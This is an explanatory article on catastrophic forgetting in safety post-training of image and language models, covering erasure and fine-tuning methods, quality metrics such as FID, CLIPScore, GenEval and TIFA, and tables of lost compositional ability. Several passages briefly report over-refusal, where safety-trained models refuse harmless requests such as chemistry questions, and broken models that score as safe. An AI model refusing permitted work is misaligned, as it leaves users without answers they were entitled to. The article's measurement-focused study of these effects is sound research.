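# Catastrophic forgetting in the safety post-training of generative models

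## What safety post-training does and what a model can forget

Safety post-training is further training of a finished generative model to make harmful outputs rarer. Developers use it on image models that can produce nudity or violence, and on language models that would otherwise answer dangerous questions. It often works, but it also often damages abilities that developers didn't intend to change. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model from 2022, with versions of it trained by various methods to stop producing nudity. When prompted for "a green banana and a brown dog", the original model produced the scene correctly. Several of the safety-trained versions left out one of the objects or gave it some of the other's colour, although the prompt has nothing to do with nudity.

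Researchers call this kind of damage catastrophic forgetting. A rough picture of how the models work helps explain why it happens.

### How the models generate images and text

A text-to-image diffusion model has two parts that matter here. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The denoiser starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image is left, and at every step it reads the prompt vectors through layers known as cross-attention. (In Stable Diffusion the denoiser works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.)

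To train the denoiser, developers take an image $x_0$ with its caption, add random noise $\epsilon$ to it, and have the denoiser predict the noise. The amount of noise depends on a time step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost all image) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as $t$ grows. With $c$ for the caption's vectors and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the denoiser's prediction, the loss is the average squared error:

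$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2\,\big]$$

This loss has no separate term for counting or colour. The model learns those skills because they help it predict the noise. For example, the words "brown dog" reduce the error only if the denoiser applies the brown to the dog. Compositional ability, meaning getting the objects, counts, colours and positions in a prompt right together, is therefore a by-product of predicting noise on a huge and varied set of captioned images. Further training on a narrower set does not specifically maintain it.

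A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. A program then picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Reasoning models work the same way but write out a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer.

### Four ways to make a finished model safer

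Retraining a large model from scratch on cleaner data costs too much, so developers modify the finished one.

Concept erasure, also called unlearning, changes an image model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Some methods fine-tune the whole denoiser and others rewrite particular layers. Some of the more aggressive methods raise the loss on the unwanted concept while keeping the loss low on a "retention set" of material the model should still handle. Successful erasure is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting model because, as Komaei Koma and colleagues point out, a model that returned a black image for every prompt would get a perfect erasure score.

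Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given examples. For a language model, these are typically harmful questions answered with refusals. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 such examples for five passes, which cut its share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%. Similar methods for image models train only the text encoder and leave the denoiser frozen. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach, which pairs each unsafe prompt with a safe counterpart and moves the unsafe prompt's vectors towards those that the original encoder gave the safe one. Most of these methods also add a term that keeps the vectors of each benign prompt (one that asks for nothing harmful) close to their original values.

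Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, making the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one. A model can learn from these pairs when to be cautious as well as how. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one design in which the preferred response to a harmful request begins unsafely, breaks off and starts again safely, while the preferred response to a harmless request continues without interruption.

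In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring function rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely, so no fixed target is needed. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular variant, scores several outputs for the same prompt against each other. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies GRPO to reasoning models with a four-part score: whether the reasoning includes an explicit safety assessment, whether the reasoning and answer are free of malicious content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers something useful beyond a refusal. It also mixes in mathematics and coding problems, which have their own scores, to protect reasoning. The four families of methods overlap in practice, and *SAVeR²* itself begins with a round of SFT on safety reasoning written by a stronger model.

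### Why networks forget

The phenomenon is much older than generative AI. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the early research, credits its discovery to two papers from around 1990, one by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen and the other by Roger Ratcliff. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget when they learn something new that conflicts with the old, but in the human experiments used for comparison the decline was gradual.

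French attributes the forgetting to the network storing everything in a single set of shared weights. Training on the first set of sums finds weights that get all those sums right. Training on the second set then changes the weights to reduce only the error on the new sums, so nothing in the loss prevents the network from getting the old ones wrong. At some settings, even a very small change to the weights can destroy earlier learning. Giving each skill its own weights would avoid the problem, but sharing weights also lets a network generalize to inputs it has never seen, and early remedies that reduced the sharing often made generalization worse.

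Komaei Koma and colleagues explain the banana and the dog in much the same way. They argue that concepts in a diffusion model overlap in the cross-attention layers rather than sitting in isolated components, so an edit aimed at nudity also disturbs anything else that uses the same directions, including the mechanism that attaches colours to objects. This explanation fits the errors they observed, but they inferred the overlap from the images and did not trace it inside the network.

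Safety-trained models need not forget as much as the addition network did. French also describes work in which pre-training on a random sample from a highly regular domain eliminated catastrophic interference, apparently because new examples then resembled old ones. A large pretrained model is closer to that situation, which is probably one reason its losses are often partial. The term "catastrophic forgetting" is therefore now used more loosely. *T2I-ConBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for repeated post-training of image models, applies it to any case where a model gets worse at generating concepts from pretraining as it learns new tasks. In this sense, the term covers any loss of earlier abilities, partial or total, caused by training on new data or a new objective.

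### What counts as damage

The natural measure is a subtraction: the score on benign prompts after safety post-training, minus the base model's score on the same prompts. Sun and colleagues write it out for reasoning. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before safety training and $\theta$ the weights after it. Draw benign prompts $x$ from a test distribution $\mathcal{D}$, let the model $\pi_\theta$ produce an output $y$ for each, and rate it with a score $R$. Then

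$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[R(x,y)], \qquad \Delta = J(\theta) - J(\theta_0)$$

A negative $\Delta$ means damage. The safety tax is the size of the drop, $\max(0, -\Delta)$, so a model that improves has a safety tax of zero. The same formula works for image models if $\mathcal{D}$ holds harmless image prompts and $R$ evaluates the image.

In the refusal experiment of Huang and colleagues, average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, so $\Delta$ is about −31 points. The reasoning model had been trained from an ordinary chat model that scored 40.8%, and measured against that chat model the loss would be only 8 points. The baseline should be the model immediately before safety training, because otherwise the gains from reasoning training hide most of the damage.

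The difference can also be positive. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on GenEval, a benchmark of compositional ability. The base model scored 42.1%. An erasure method called RECE lowered the score to 38.4%, while reinforcement learning on nudity-related prompts alone raised it to 44.1%. Adding GenEval prompts to the training raised it further, to 47.8%, but that result is less informative about forgetting because the model was trained on the skill being tested. Even in that run, counting accuracy fell from 31.6% to 30.0%, although the average score rose.

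A drop in the benchmark score also doesn't establish that an ability is gone. The ability may only be suppressed, so that a little retraining would bring it back. Early researchers tested for this by retraining the network on the old material and measuring how long relearning took, a method they called "savings." French reports that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, but that later work also found deeper forgetting. A benchmark score looks the same in both cases. In image models whose safety training touched only the text encoder, the denoiser's weights have not changed, so it can still draw a brown dog if it gets the right vectors. Restoring the original text encoder would recover the lost abilities, along with the harmful ones. It is harder to determine how much a developer could recover while keeping the model safe, and the benchmark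 score does not measure this.

Refusals also need to be measured separately. If a language model refuses a harmless chemistry question, a benchmark that checks only for correct answers counts an error, even though the model may be able to answer it correctly. Sun and colleagues therefore report over-refusal separately from reasoning ability. Safety training can also be followed by wrong answers that are not refusals. Huang and colleagues print an exchange in which the user asks for a certain Spanish swear word. The original reasoning model gave the correct word. After safety training on long reasoned refusals, the model still answered with vulgar words, but not the correct one. One exchange proves little, but it is an example of a wrong answer that excessive caution cannot explain.

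### Alignment tax and safety tax

The idea of an "alignment tax" predates these experiments. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* attributes the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, with popularizing the term. In this older usage, the tax is whatever an aligned system additionally requires or loses compared with an unaligned one. The Alignment Forum's entry, by markovial and Dakara, lists developer time, additional compute and lost performance, and treats "safety tax" as a synonym.

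Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from development costs and delays before release. It proposes measuring lost performance by how much more compute the aligned model needs at inference to match its old score. If the model always needs two attempts where it used to need one, the tax is 100%. Refusals of legitimate requests count toward this tax, which makes sense from a customer's point of view, since the customer goes without an answer either way. But counting them together is less helpful for finding out what training did to the model. A developer can fix an overcautious model by teaching it which requests are harmless, but that would not restore a lost ability, such as painting a dog the right color.

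Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made an early measurement on language models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They compared coding performance with and without a long prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. The smaller models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. This result has little bearing on forgetting, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. Askell and colleagues also trained the effect of the prompt into the weights, and found a small loss on Lambada, a language benchmark.

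Huang and colleagues used "safety tax" in its narrower sense in 2025, for the reasoning accuracy that their models lost in safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) follows the same lineage, from Askell's alignment tax to Huang's safety tax. The narrower definition excludes development costs and delays, as well as the side effects of training a model to be more helpful or better at following instructions. Wang and colleagues extend the term from reasoning to general performance, but they define it as a sacrifice that fine-tuning on safety data "inevitably" brings. That is too strong for safety post-training in general, because the nudity-only training in *SafeDiffusion-R1* left the average compositional score slightly higher than before. The subject here is damage to ability, but later training on harmless data can also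 undo safety training. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

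## How loss of output quality is measured

The safety tax is the difference between a model's scores before and after safety training, so its size depends on which metric a researcher picks. The two most common metrics for image models, FID and CLIPScore, rate the output as a whole. Newer benchmarks check separately whether the output matches the objects, counts and colours in the prompt. On the same pair of models, FID and CLIPScore can show almost no loss while the newer benchmarks show a substantial one.

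### FID and CLIPScore

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. Researchers generate thousands of images, usually from captions in COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday photographs. They run the generated images and the real photographs through Inception, an image-recognition network, and record its internal features for each image as a vector. Then they summarize each set by its average vector $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary together, and compare the summaries:

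$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. The first term is the distance between the averages, and the second grows as the two sets differ more in spread. Two sets with identical statistics have an FID of zero.

The FID formula does not use the prompts. Shuffling the generated images among the prompts, so that a request for a dog got a picture of a bus, would not change the FID. It rises when images become blurred, distorted or repetitive, but a dog of the wrong colour barely affects it as long as the picture still looks like a photograph.

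FID can also get worse while a model gets better at following prompts. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, the FID of the model that gained on GenEval rose from 37.35 to 52.28. The paper attributes the increase to training on generated images, which differ from COCO photographs. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

CLIPScore does take the prompt into account. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors, trained so that an image and its caption point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector $u$ and the prompt's vector $v$:

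$$\text{CLIPScore} = \cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Many papers multiply CLIPScore by 100. The cosine can run from −1 to 1, but in practice the scores fall in a narrow range. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 0.313. The erasure method EraseDiff damaged the model so badly that its FID reached 307.70, yet the damaged model scores 0.179, more than half the original. A drop of one or two hundredths can therefore be serious.

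CLIP is also poor at counting. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) compared CLIPScore with human judgments of 1,200 images. CLIPScore has no pass mark, so the study used the cut-off that worked best for each type of prompt. Even with these cut-offs, CLIPScore agreed with people on 80% of images, compared with 83% for the paper's own object-detection method and 88% between two people. CLIPScore was slightly better than the object-detection method on prompts for a single object or a single colour, but 22 percentage points worse on counting.

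### Checking the prompt item by item

GenEval, the benchmark that came out of that work, has 553 short prompts built from templates. Of these, 80 ask for one object, 99 for two different objects, 80 for two to four of the same object, 94 for an object in a given colour, 100 for two objects in a given position relative to each other, and 100 for two objects in two different colours. (The last task is called attribute binding.) The model draws four images per prompt, and a program checks each image in steps:

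1. An object detector trained on COCO finds the objects and their outlines. If a requested object is missing, the image fails.
2. For counting prompts, the program compares the number of detected objects with the number in the prompt. It accepts only detections with a confidence of at least 0.9, against 0.3 elsewhere, because the detector tends to report too many doubtful objects when several of the same type are present.
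3. For position prompts, it compares the centres of the two objects and requires a minimum distance between them.
4. For colour prompts, it cuts out each object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to pick the best-fitting colour name.

An image scores 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the average of the six task averages.

GenEval's detector makes mistakes with objects that have holes, overlapping objects of the same type, and clip art. GenEval is also a poor measure of how good an image looks. *DynEval* (2026) reports that GenEval often gives high scores to distorted images that people rate low.

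The detector is also less reliable on images from newer models. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 23,000 human judgments of images from eight models. GenEval's score was within 2.4 points of the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, released in 2025. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way to improve composition during generation, reports that of 227 images GenEval had marked wrong, GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be correct. This matters little for experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose images are much like those the detector handled well. For a current model, though, safety training could change the GenEval score by changing the style of the images, even if the model followed prompts as well as before.

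T2I-CompBench++ is broader, with eight categories: colour, shape, texture, 2D position, 3D position, number, non-spatial relations, and complex prompts that combine several demands. It also uses specialized models, such as object detectors and image-text matching models, to score each category between 0 and 1. A language model wrote some of the prompts, and Kamath and colleagues point out that some of these, such as one about the flavours of an aged wine, describe things that can't be drawn.

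The non-spatial category appears to be CLIPScore. Yousaf and colleagues include a "CLIPScore" column in their T2I-CompBench++ results, where the base model scores 0.31. This matches the base model's non-spatial score reported by Komaei Koma and colleagues, who found that EraseDiff lost 97% of its colour score but only 36% of its non-spatial score. Averaging all eight categories therefore makes the damage look smaller, because the non-spatial score changes much less than the others.

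TIFA, short for Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with Question Answering, can handle freely worded prompts. A language model turns each prompt into questions with known answers. The image model generates an image from the prompt, and a visual question-answering model answers the questions from that image. The score is the share of its answers that match the known ones. The benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, two thirds of them yes-or-no and the rest multiple choice. The questions also cover things that GenEval doesn't test, such as food, materials and activities.

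TIFA's accuracy depends on the model that answers the questions. The original version used models such as BLIP-2, while Yousaf and colleagues used a newer Qwen model, so their scores are not directly comparable with older ones. *DynEval* gives examples where TIFA's ratings differ substantially from human ones. When Kamath and colleagues tested TIFA on their own prompts, it ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 91.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a single question about whether the image fits the whole prompt. A refined version of TIFA, which combines separate judgments of each element of the prompt, reached 94.5%. When researchers compare a model before and after safety training, many of these errors should cancel, since the same judge rates both sets of images.

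### One prompt through both measures

CLIPScore can fail to detect that a picture shows the wrong number of objects. It measures how closely CLIP's vector for the picture aligns with its vector for the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "three golden retrievers" and a safety-trained model draws two. The picture still has the right animal, breed and colour, so it scores about the same as a correct picture would, and it may even score higher if the two dogs are especially clear.

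Suppose the prompt asks for three golden retrievers and the image shows two. TIFA would use questions such as "Is there a dog?", "What breed is it?" and "How many dogs are there?" The answers from the image are "yes", "golden retriever" and "two". The third is wrong, so the image scores two out of three. GenEval would be stricter. Its detector can identify dogs but not their breeds, so the prompt would have to be "a photo of three dogs", and the image would score zero because the count is wrong.

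Yousaf and colleagues show one case where a safety-trained model failed to draw a yellow beak and another where it got the colours and number of some vases wrong. In these examples, the wrong images had higher CLIPScores than the base model's images but lower TIFA scores.

### What FID and CLIPScore missed in DES

Yousaf and colleagues then measured the same gap over whole benchmarks. Their main example is DES, one of the methods that retrain only the text encoder. It is very effective: the share of unsafe prompts and attacks that produced nudity fell from 67.6% to 1.0%. The cost depends on the measure:

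| Measure | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | After DES |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 17.23 | 16.23 |
| CLIPScore × 100 | 26.5 | 25.5 |
| TIFA | 76.3 | 71.6 |
| TIFA, food questions only | 84.1 | 71.1 |
| GenEval, four of the six tasks | 60.8 | 56.7 |
| DPG-Bench, 100 long prompts | 56.1 | 44.5 |

The safety-trained model scores better than the original on FID but 4.7 points worse on TIFA, which amounts to about 1,200 additional wrong answers, or three for every ten images. Accuracy fell by 13.0 points on food questions but by only 1.2 on spatial questions. Yousaf and colleagues trace this difference to changes in the text encoder.

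They also propose their own remedy, so they had a reason to look for a measure on which earlier methods do badly. But the loss also appears on benchmarks other than TIFA. GenEval uses a different judge and shows a similar relative drop. The loss is larger on DPG-Bench, where the prompts average 66 words and GPT-4o is the judge.

The evidence is stronger against FID than against CLIPScore. Yousaf and colleagues tested eight existing safety methods, and CLIPScore ranks them in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie. FID ranks them incorrectly, for example by favouring AdvUnlearn (TIFA score 63.1) over SLD (73.9). So CLIPScore did detect the damage, at least when averaged over many images, but a one-point drop looks negligible to a reader who doesn't know how narrow the scale is.

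Yousaf and colleagues argue that CLIPScore misses damage to particular categories, because DES's images scored about 0.30 in every category, including food. This is limited evidence because it includes only scores from after safety training, and the base model might have scored higher on food.

Earlier safety papers relied heavily on FID and CLIPScore. Of the twelve papers that Yousaf and colleagues list, ten report both measures, SalUn reports only FID, and SafeR-CLIP reports only CLIPScore. Nine of the twelve used COCO captions, and only SLD added a human study. STEREO measured the quality of its output on unsafe prompts. The list covers only FID and CLIPScore, so some of the papers may also have run a more detailed test.

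### SPQR, a combined score

Reporting one number for safety and another for quality makes it hard to rank methods. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, combine four numbers into one:

- **Safety (S)** is the share of harmful prompts for which automatic detectors find nothing harmful in the image.
- **Prompt adherence (P)** is the model's CLIPScore divided by that of Stable Diffusion 3.
- **Quality (Q)** is the FID, rescaled so that the best method in the comparison gets a value just below 1 and the worst a value just above 0.
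- **Robustness (R)** reflects how well the safety training survives later fine-tuning on harmless data.

The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{SPQR} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{S}+\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{R}}$$

The SPQR score is a harmonic mean, so one low component lowers it sharply. EraseDiff scores 0.988 for safety, 0.593 for prompt adherence, 0.050 for quality and 0.726 for robustness. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 0.59, but EraseDiff's SPQR score is only 0.166 because of its low quality score.

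The formula works well for obviously broken models, but less well for models that produce attractive images of the wrong thing, because its two middle terms are CLIPScore and FID. AdvUnlearn gets 0.953 for prompt adherence (P), but when Komaei Koma and colleagues tested it on a nearly identical base model, the average T2I-CompBench++ score fell by 36.6%, while FID rose only from 17.87 to 18.48. Measuring P with TIFA or GenEval instead of CLIPScore would fix much of this without changing the formula.

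The scores are hard to interpret for two other reasons. The scaling of Q depends on the best and worst methods in the comparison, so adding one very poor method raises the quality scores of most others. The robustness values also don't fit the published formula, $R = 1/(1+e^{\Delta_h})$, where $\Delta_h$ is the increase in the percentage of harmful outputs. Under this formula, a model that doesn't change should get 0.5. SalUn produced harmful images for 0.2% of prompts before the fine-tuning, so it could improve by at most 0.2 points and reach 0.55, but the paper lists 0.726. The published values probably come from a different scaling. Alam and colleagues say that the ranking matters more than the absolute score.

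### Why scores from different papers rarely match

Three papers on safety training report a GenEval score for the same base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. One says 42.1, one 45.9 and one 60.8. Most of this spread comes from the choice of tasks:

| Task (% correct) | Ghosh and colleagues | *SafeDiffusion-R1* | Komaei Koma and colleagues | Yousaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98 | 97.8 | 92.5 | 98.1 |
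| Two objects | 36 | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 |
| Counting | 35 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 36.9 |
| Colours | 73 | 74.7 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| Position | 1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | left out |
| Attribute binding | 7 | 5.8 | left out | left out |
| Reported average | 42 | 42.1 | 45.9 | 60.8 |

The first four tasks in the *SafeDiffusion-R1* column average 60.9, almost exactly what Yousaf and colleagues report. The first five average 49.4 rather than 45.9, so Komaei Koma and colleagues also got somewhat lower scores on the same tasks.

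The measured loss also depends on which tasks are averaged. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, the erasure method RECE lost 3.7 points on the six-task average. Averaged over only four of those tasks, the loss for the same images would be 5.3 points. The relative loss is about 9% either way, so losses are safer to compare across papers as percentages of the base score than as points.

When the base score is close to zero, a difference of a few images can produce a large percentage change. Yousaf and colleagues left out position and attribute binding for this reason. Komaei Koma and colleagues kept position, and report that several methods lost 38.5% of the ability. GenEval has 100 position prompts with four images each, and the published percentages are consistent with a base model that got 13 of the 400 images right. If so, the 38.5% loss is five images, and the 7.7% gain they report for another method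 is one image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 can barely place objects where a prompt asks, so an experiment on it provides almost no evidence about whether safety training damages this skill.

Ghosh and colleagues found that the overall score also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about one point when the same model generates the images again from different random noise. The two-point gain in *SafeDiffusion-R1* after training on nudity prompts alone is therefore weak evidence of an improvement, though it makes a large loss unlikely.

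T2I-CompBench++ has a similar problem with baselines. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured a shape score of 0.326 for the base model, and 11 of their 17 safety-trained models scored higher, by up to 18.5%. Training a model to remove nudity is unlikely to make it better at shapes. Yousaf and colleagues measured 0.38 for the same base model, and only one of the 11 would still show a gain against that baseline. The apparent improvement may be mostly due to a baseline score that was low by chance.

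FID is the hardest to compare, because it depends on the reference photographs, the prompts and the number of images. With 10,000 images, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 17.23 in one paper and 17.87 in another. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reported 37.35 using a COCO set of about 3,000 prompts. Small samples raise FID because noise in the estimated covariance matrices adds to the measured difference. In another *SafeDiffusion-R1* test, apparently on prompts about nudity, the base model scored 90.91. Scores for safety-trained models vary just as much. AdvUnlearn has an FID of around 18 to 21 in the papers by Komaei Koma and Yousaf. In *SPQR*, later fine-tuning lowered its FID by 57 points, so it must have started above 57.

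CLIPScore varies less between papers, but reported scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 still include 0.247, 0.265 and 0.313. For all of these measures, comparing scores within one paper is much more informative than comparing them across papers.

### Broken models and safety scores

Safety scores can also be misleading if nobody checks output quality. The hypothetical model that returns only black images is the extreme case, but a nudity detector also finds very little in images too garbled to contain a recognizable body. In tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, two erasure methods, EraseDiff and Scissorhands, both prevented nudity on 100% of the test prompts, but their average GenEval score was 1.6%, which means the resulting models could hardly draw other things.

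For comparison, *SafeDiffusion-R1* deliberately produced a model that scored as safer but generated worse images. It trained the model only on unsafe prompts and rewarded images for *not* matching them. The average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID, which is higher for worse images, rose from 90.91 to 167.49. Any image unrelated to the prompt can receive this reward, and nothing in the training encourages good images.

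Komaei Koma and colleagues use a more direct check. They rewrite each unsafe prompt without its unsafe part, so that "a naked man" becomes "a man", and use a question-answering model to test whether the image matches the rewritten prompt. The base model scores 0.273. ResAlign-u and AdvUnlearn both blocked all the nudity, so their erasure scores are equal, but ResAlign-u scores 0.242 on this check and AdvUnlearn scores 0.097.

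With language models, the error can go in either direction. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. This was not safety training, but the measurement problem is the same. One task required a single letter in answer to multiple-choice science questions, and another required "true" or "false" in answer to reading questions. Some of the models then answered everything that way. When a user described killing a friend and requested a guide to destroying the evidence, one model replied only "FALSE".

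Llama Guard, the automatic judge, classified that reply and many other meaningless ones as unsafe, which inflated the harm rates. One Qwen model's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on the multiple-choice questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge misclassified a loss of capability as a loss of safety, and that "safe" would have been more appropriate because a stray letter contains no harmful information. But that verdict would have made a model that had stopped writing sentences look exceptionally safe. Neither verdict shows how safely the model would behave if it could still answer properly.

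One recommendation is to report perplexity alongside every safety score. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, in this case GPT-2, and high values usually indicate incoherent text. In the experiments behind this recommendation, the harm rate rose along with perplexity, which suggests that the judge was labeling broken language as harmful. This check takes little compute, but it detects only broken language. A fluent answer with an arithmetic error has low perplexity, just as a sharp image of two dogs has a good CLIPScore when the prompt asked for three.

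## Which abilities image models lose

Komaei Koma and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind. They applied 16 methods of removing nudity to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the results on T2I-CompBench++, leaving out any prompt that mentioned nudity. One method, ResAlign, has two versions, one favouring utility (ResAlign-u) and one favouring safety (ResAlign-s), so they tested 17 models in all. They also tested twelve of these on GenEval. They measured safety by counting how often nudity was removed across 200 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images.

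### Damage by ability

The table gives the published average change for each ability on T2I-CompBench++ and the median change across the 17 models.

| Ability | Base model's score | Average change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D position | 0.117 | −41% | −31% |
| Colour | 0.357 | −29% | −15% |
| Texture | 0.397 | −26% | −14% |
| Numeracy | 0.449 | −23% | −5% |
| 3D position | 0.299 | −20% | −7% |
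| Complex prompts | 0.313 | −18% | −7% |
| Shape | 0.326 | −10% | +6% |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.308 | −7% | −2% |

(The published averages are slightly worse than the 17 individual results imply. Those average −38% for 2D position and −26% for colour, for example. The order of the abilities is the same either way.)

The averages and medians differ so much because four models lost between 37% and 84% of their overall score, which pulls every average down. In numeracy, the clearest example, the average loss is 23% but the median loss is only 5%, so a typical method did little harm to counting on this benchmark.

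The loss in 2D position is more widespread, affecting 16 of the 17 models. The base model's score is very low, so a slightly lucky result could make all the other models look worse. But Yousaf and colleagues measured nearly the same base score, 0.11, and of the eight earlier safety methods they tested on this benchmark, five scored lower and none scored higher. The loss is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

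The last two rows of the table probably understate the damage, because the base score for shape is doubtful and non-spatial relations appear to have been scored with CLIPScore. The non-spatial prompts are mostly about actions, such as one person talking to another. On TIFA's activity questions, accuracy fell by an average of 18% across the eight earlier methods that Yousaf and colleagues tested, about as much as on food questions. The average loss was 10% for counting and 7% for locations. So actions may be among the more fragile abilities, even though they show the least damage on T2I-CompBench++.

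### Why single objects survive and pairs fail

On GenEval, the median change across the 12 models was −1% for single objects and −29% for pairs. The AdvUnlearn model, for example, drew a single object correctly 93.1% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the base model, but its success rate with two objects fell from 35.1% to 19.9%.

Part of the reason may be that pairs were already harder for the base model. It almost always gets a single object right, so it can get somewhat worse and still succeed. With pairs it fails about two times in three, and many of its successes are probably so narrow that a small disturbance could turn them into failures.

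That can't be the whole explanation. If the difficulty of the prompts followed a normal curve and safety training made every prompt harder by the same amount, a fall from 35% to 20% on pairs would come with a fall from 93% to about 84% on single objects. AdvUnlearn's single-object score didn't fall at all, so the training must have damaged an ability that the model uses only for pairs.

A likely candidate for the lost ability is matching words to regions of the image. To draw two objects, the denoiser has to give each its own region and connect each word to the right one. A model can get worse at this and still be able to draw a dog. Consistent with this explanation, Komaei Koma and colleagues report that when a prompt named several objects, AdvUnlearn's model frequently left out the ones at the start.

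The colour scores show the same pattern. AdvUnlearn lost 8% on GenEval's colour prompts, which contain one object each, and 52% on those in T2I-CompBench++, which mostly test whether each colour ends up on the right object. ESD, which fine-tunes the denoiser, lost 6% and 27%. The two benchmarks also judge colour differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

If combining things is the weak point, scores should fall more on longer prompts. In tests by Yousaf and colleagues, AdvUnlearn lost 11% on GenEval and 17% on TIFA, but 39% on the 100 long prompts of DPG-Bench. DES shows the same pattern. STEREO, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, is an exception, losing 23% on GenEval and 20% on DPG-Bench.

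The most damaged models, those trained with SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff, could not reliably draw even a single object, let alone combine several. SalUn's model drew single objects correctly only 33% of the time, and the other two did so about 5% of the time. Komaei Koma and colleagues started every model's image for a given prompt from the same random noise, so that differences between the images would reflect the safety training. SalUn and Scissorhands tended to produce repetitive backgrounds, such as brick walls, while EraseDiff put generic figures in the centre of the image regardless of the position specified in the prompt.

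### Does more safety cost more ability?

The next table shows 11 of the 17 models, ordered by how much nudity they removed. The base model's FID was 17.87.

| Model | Nudity removed | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 32.0% | −3.5% | −5.4% | 17.71 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | +0.9% | 18.04 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −15.9% | 18.82 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −11.1% | 17.96 |
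| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −4.1% | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | +1.5% | 18.34 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | not tested | 18.49 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −10.2% | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −70.2% | 22.97 |
| Scissorhands | 100% | −63.2% | −96.5% | 49.49 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −96.5% | 73.11 |

Strong removal of nudity often comes with heavy losses in composition, but the amount removed doesn't determine the size of the loss. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removing nudity and preserving composition, and some of the data fit that description. The four models with the worst damage all removed 100% of the nudity, while SPM kept composition intact but removed only 59%. However, ResAlign-u also removed 100%, and its composition loss was only 2.8%. MACE removed less nudity than ESD, UCE and ACE but damaged composition more than any of them.

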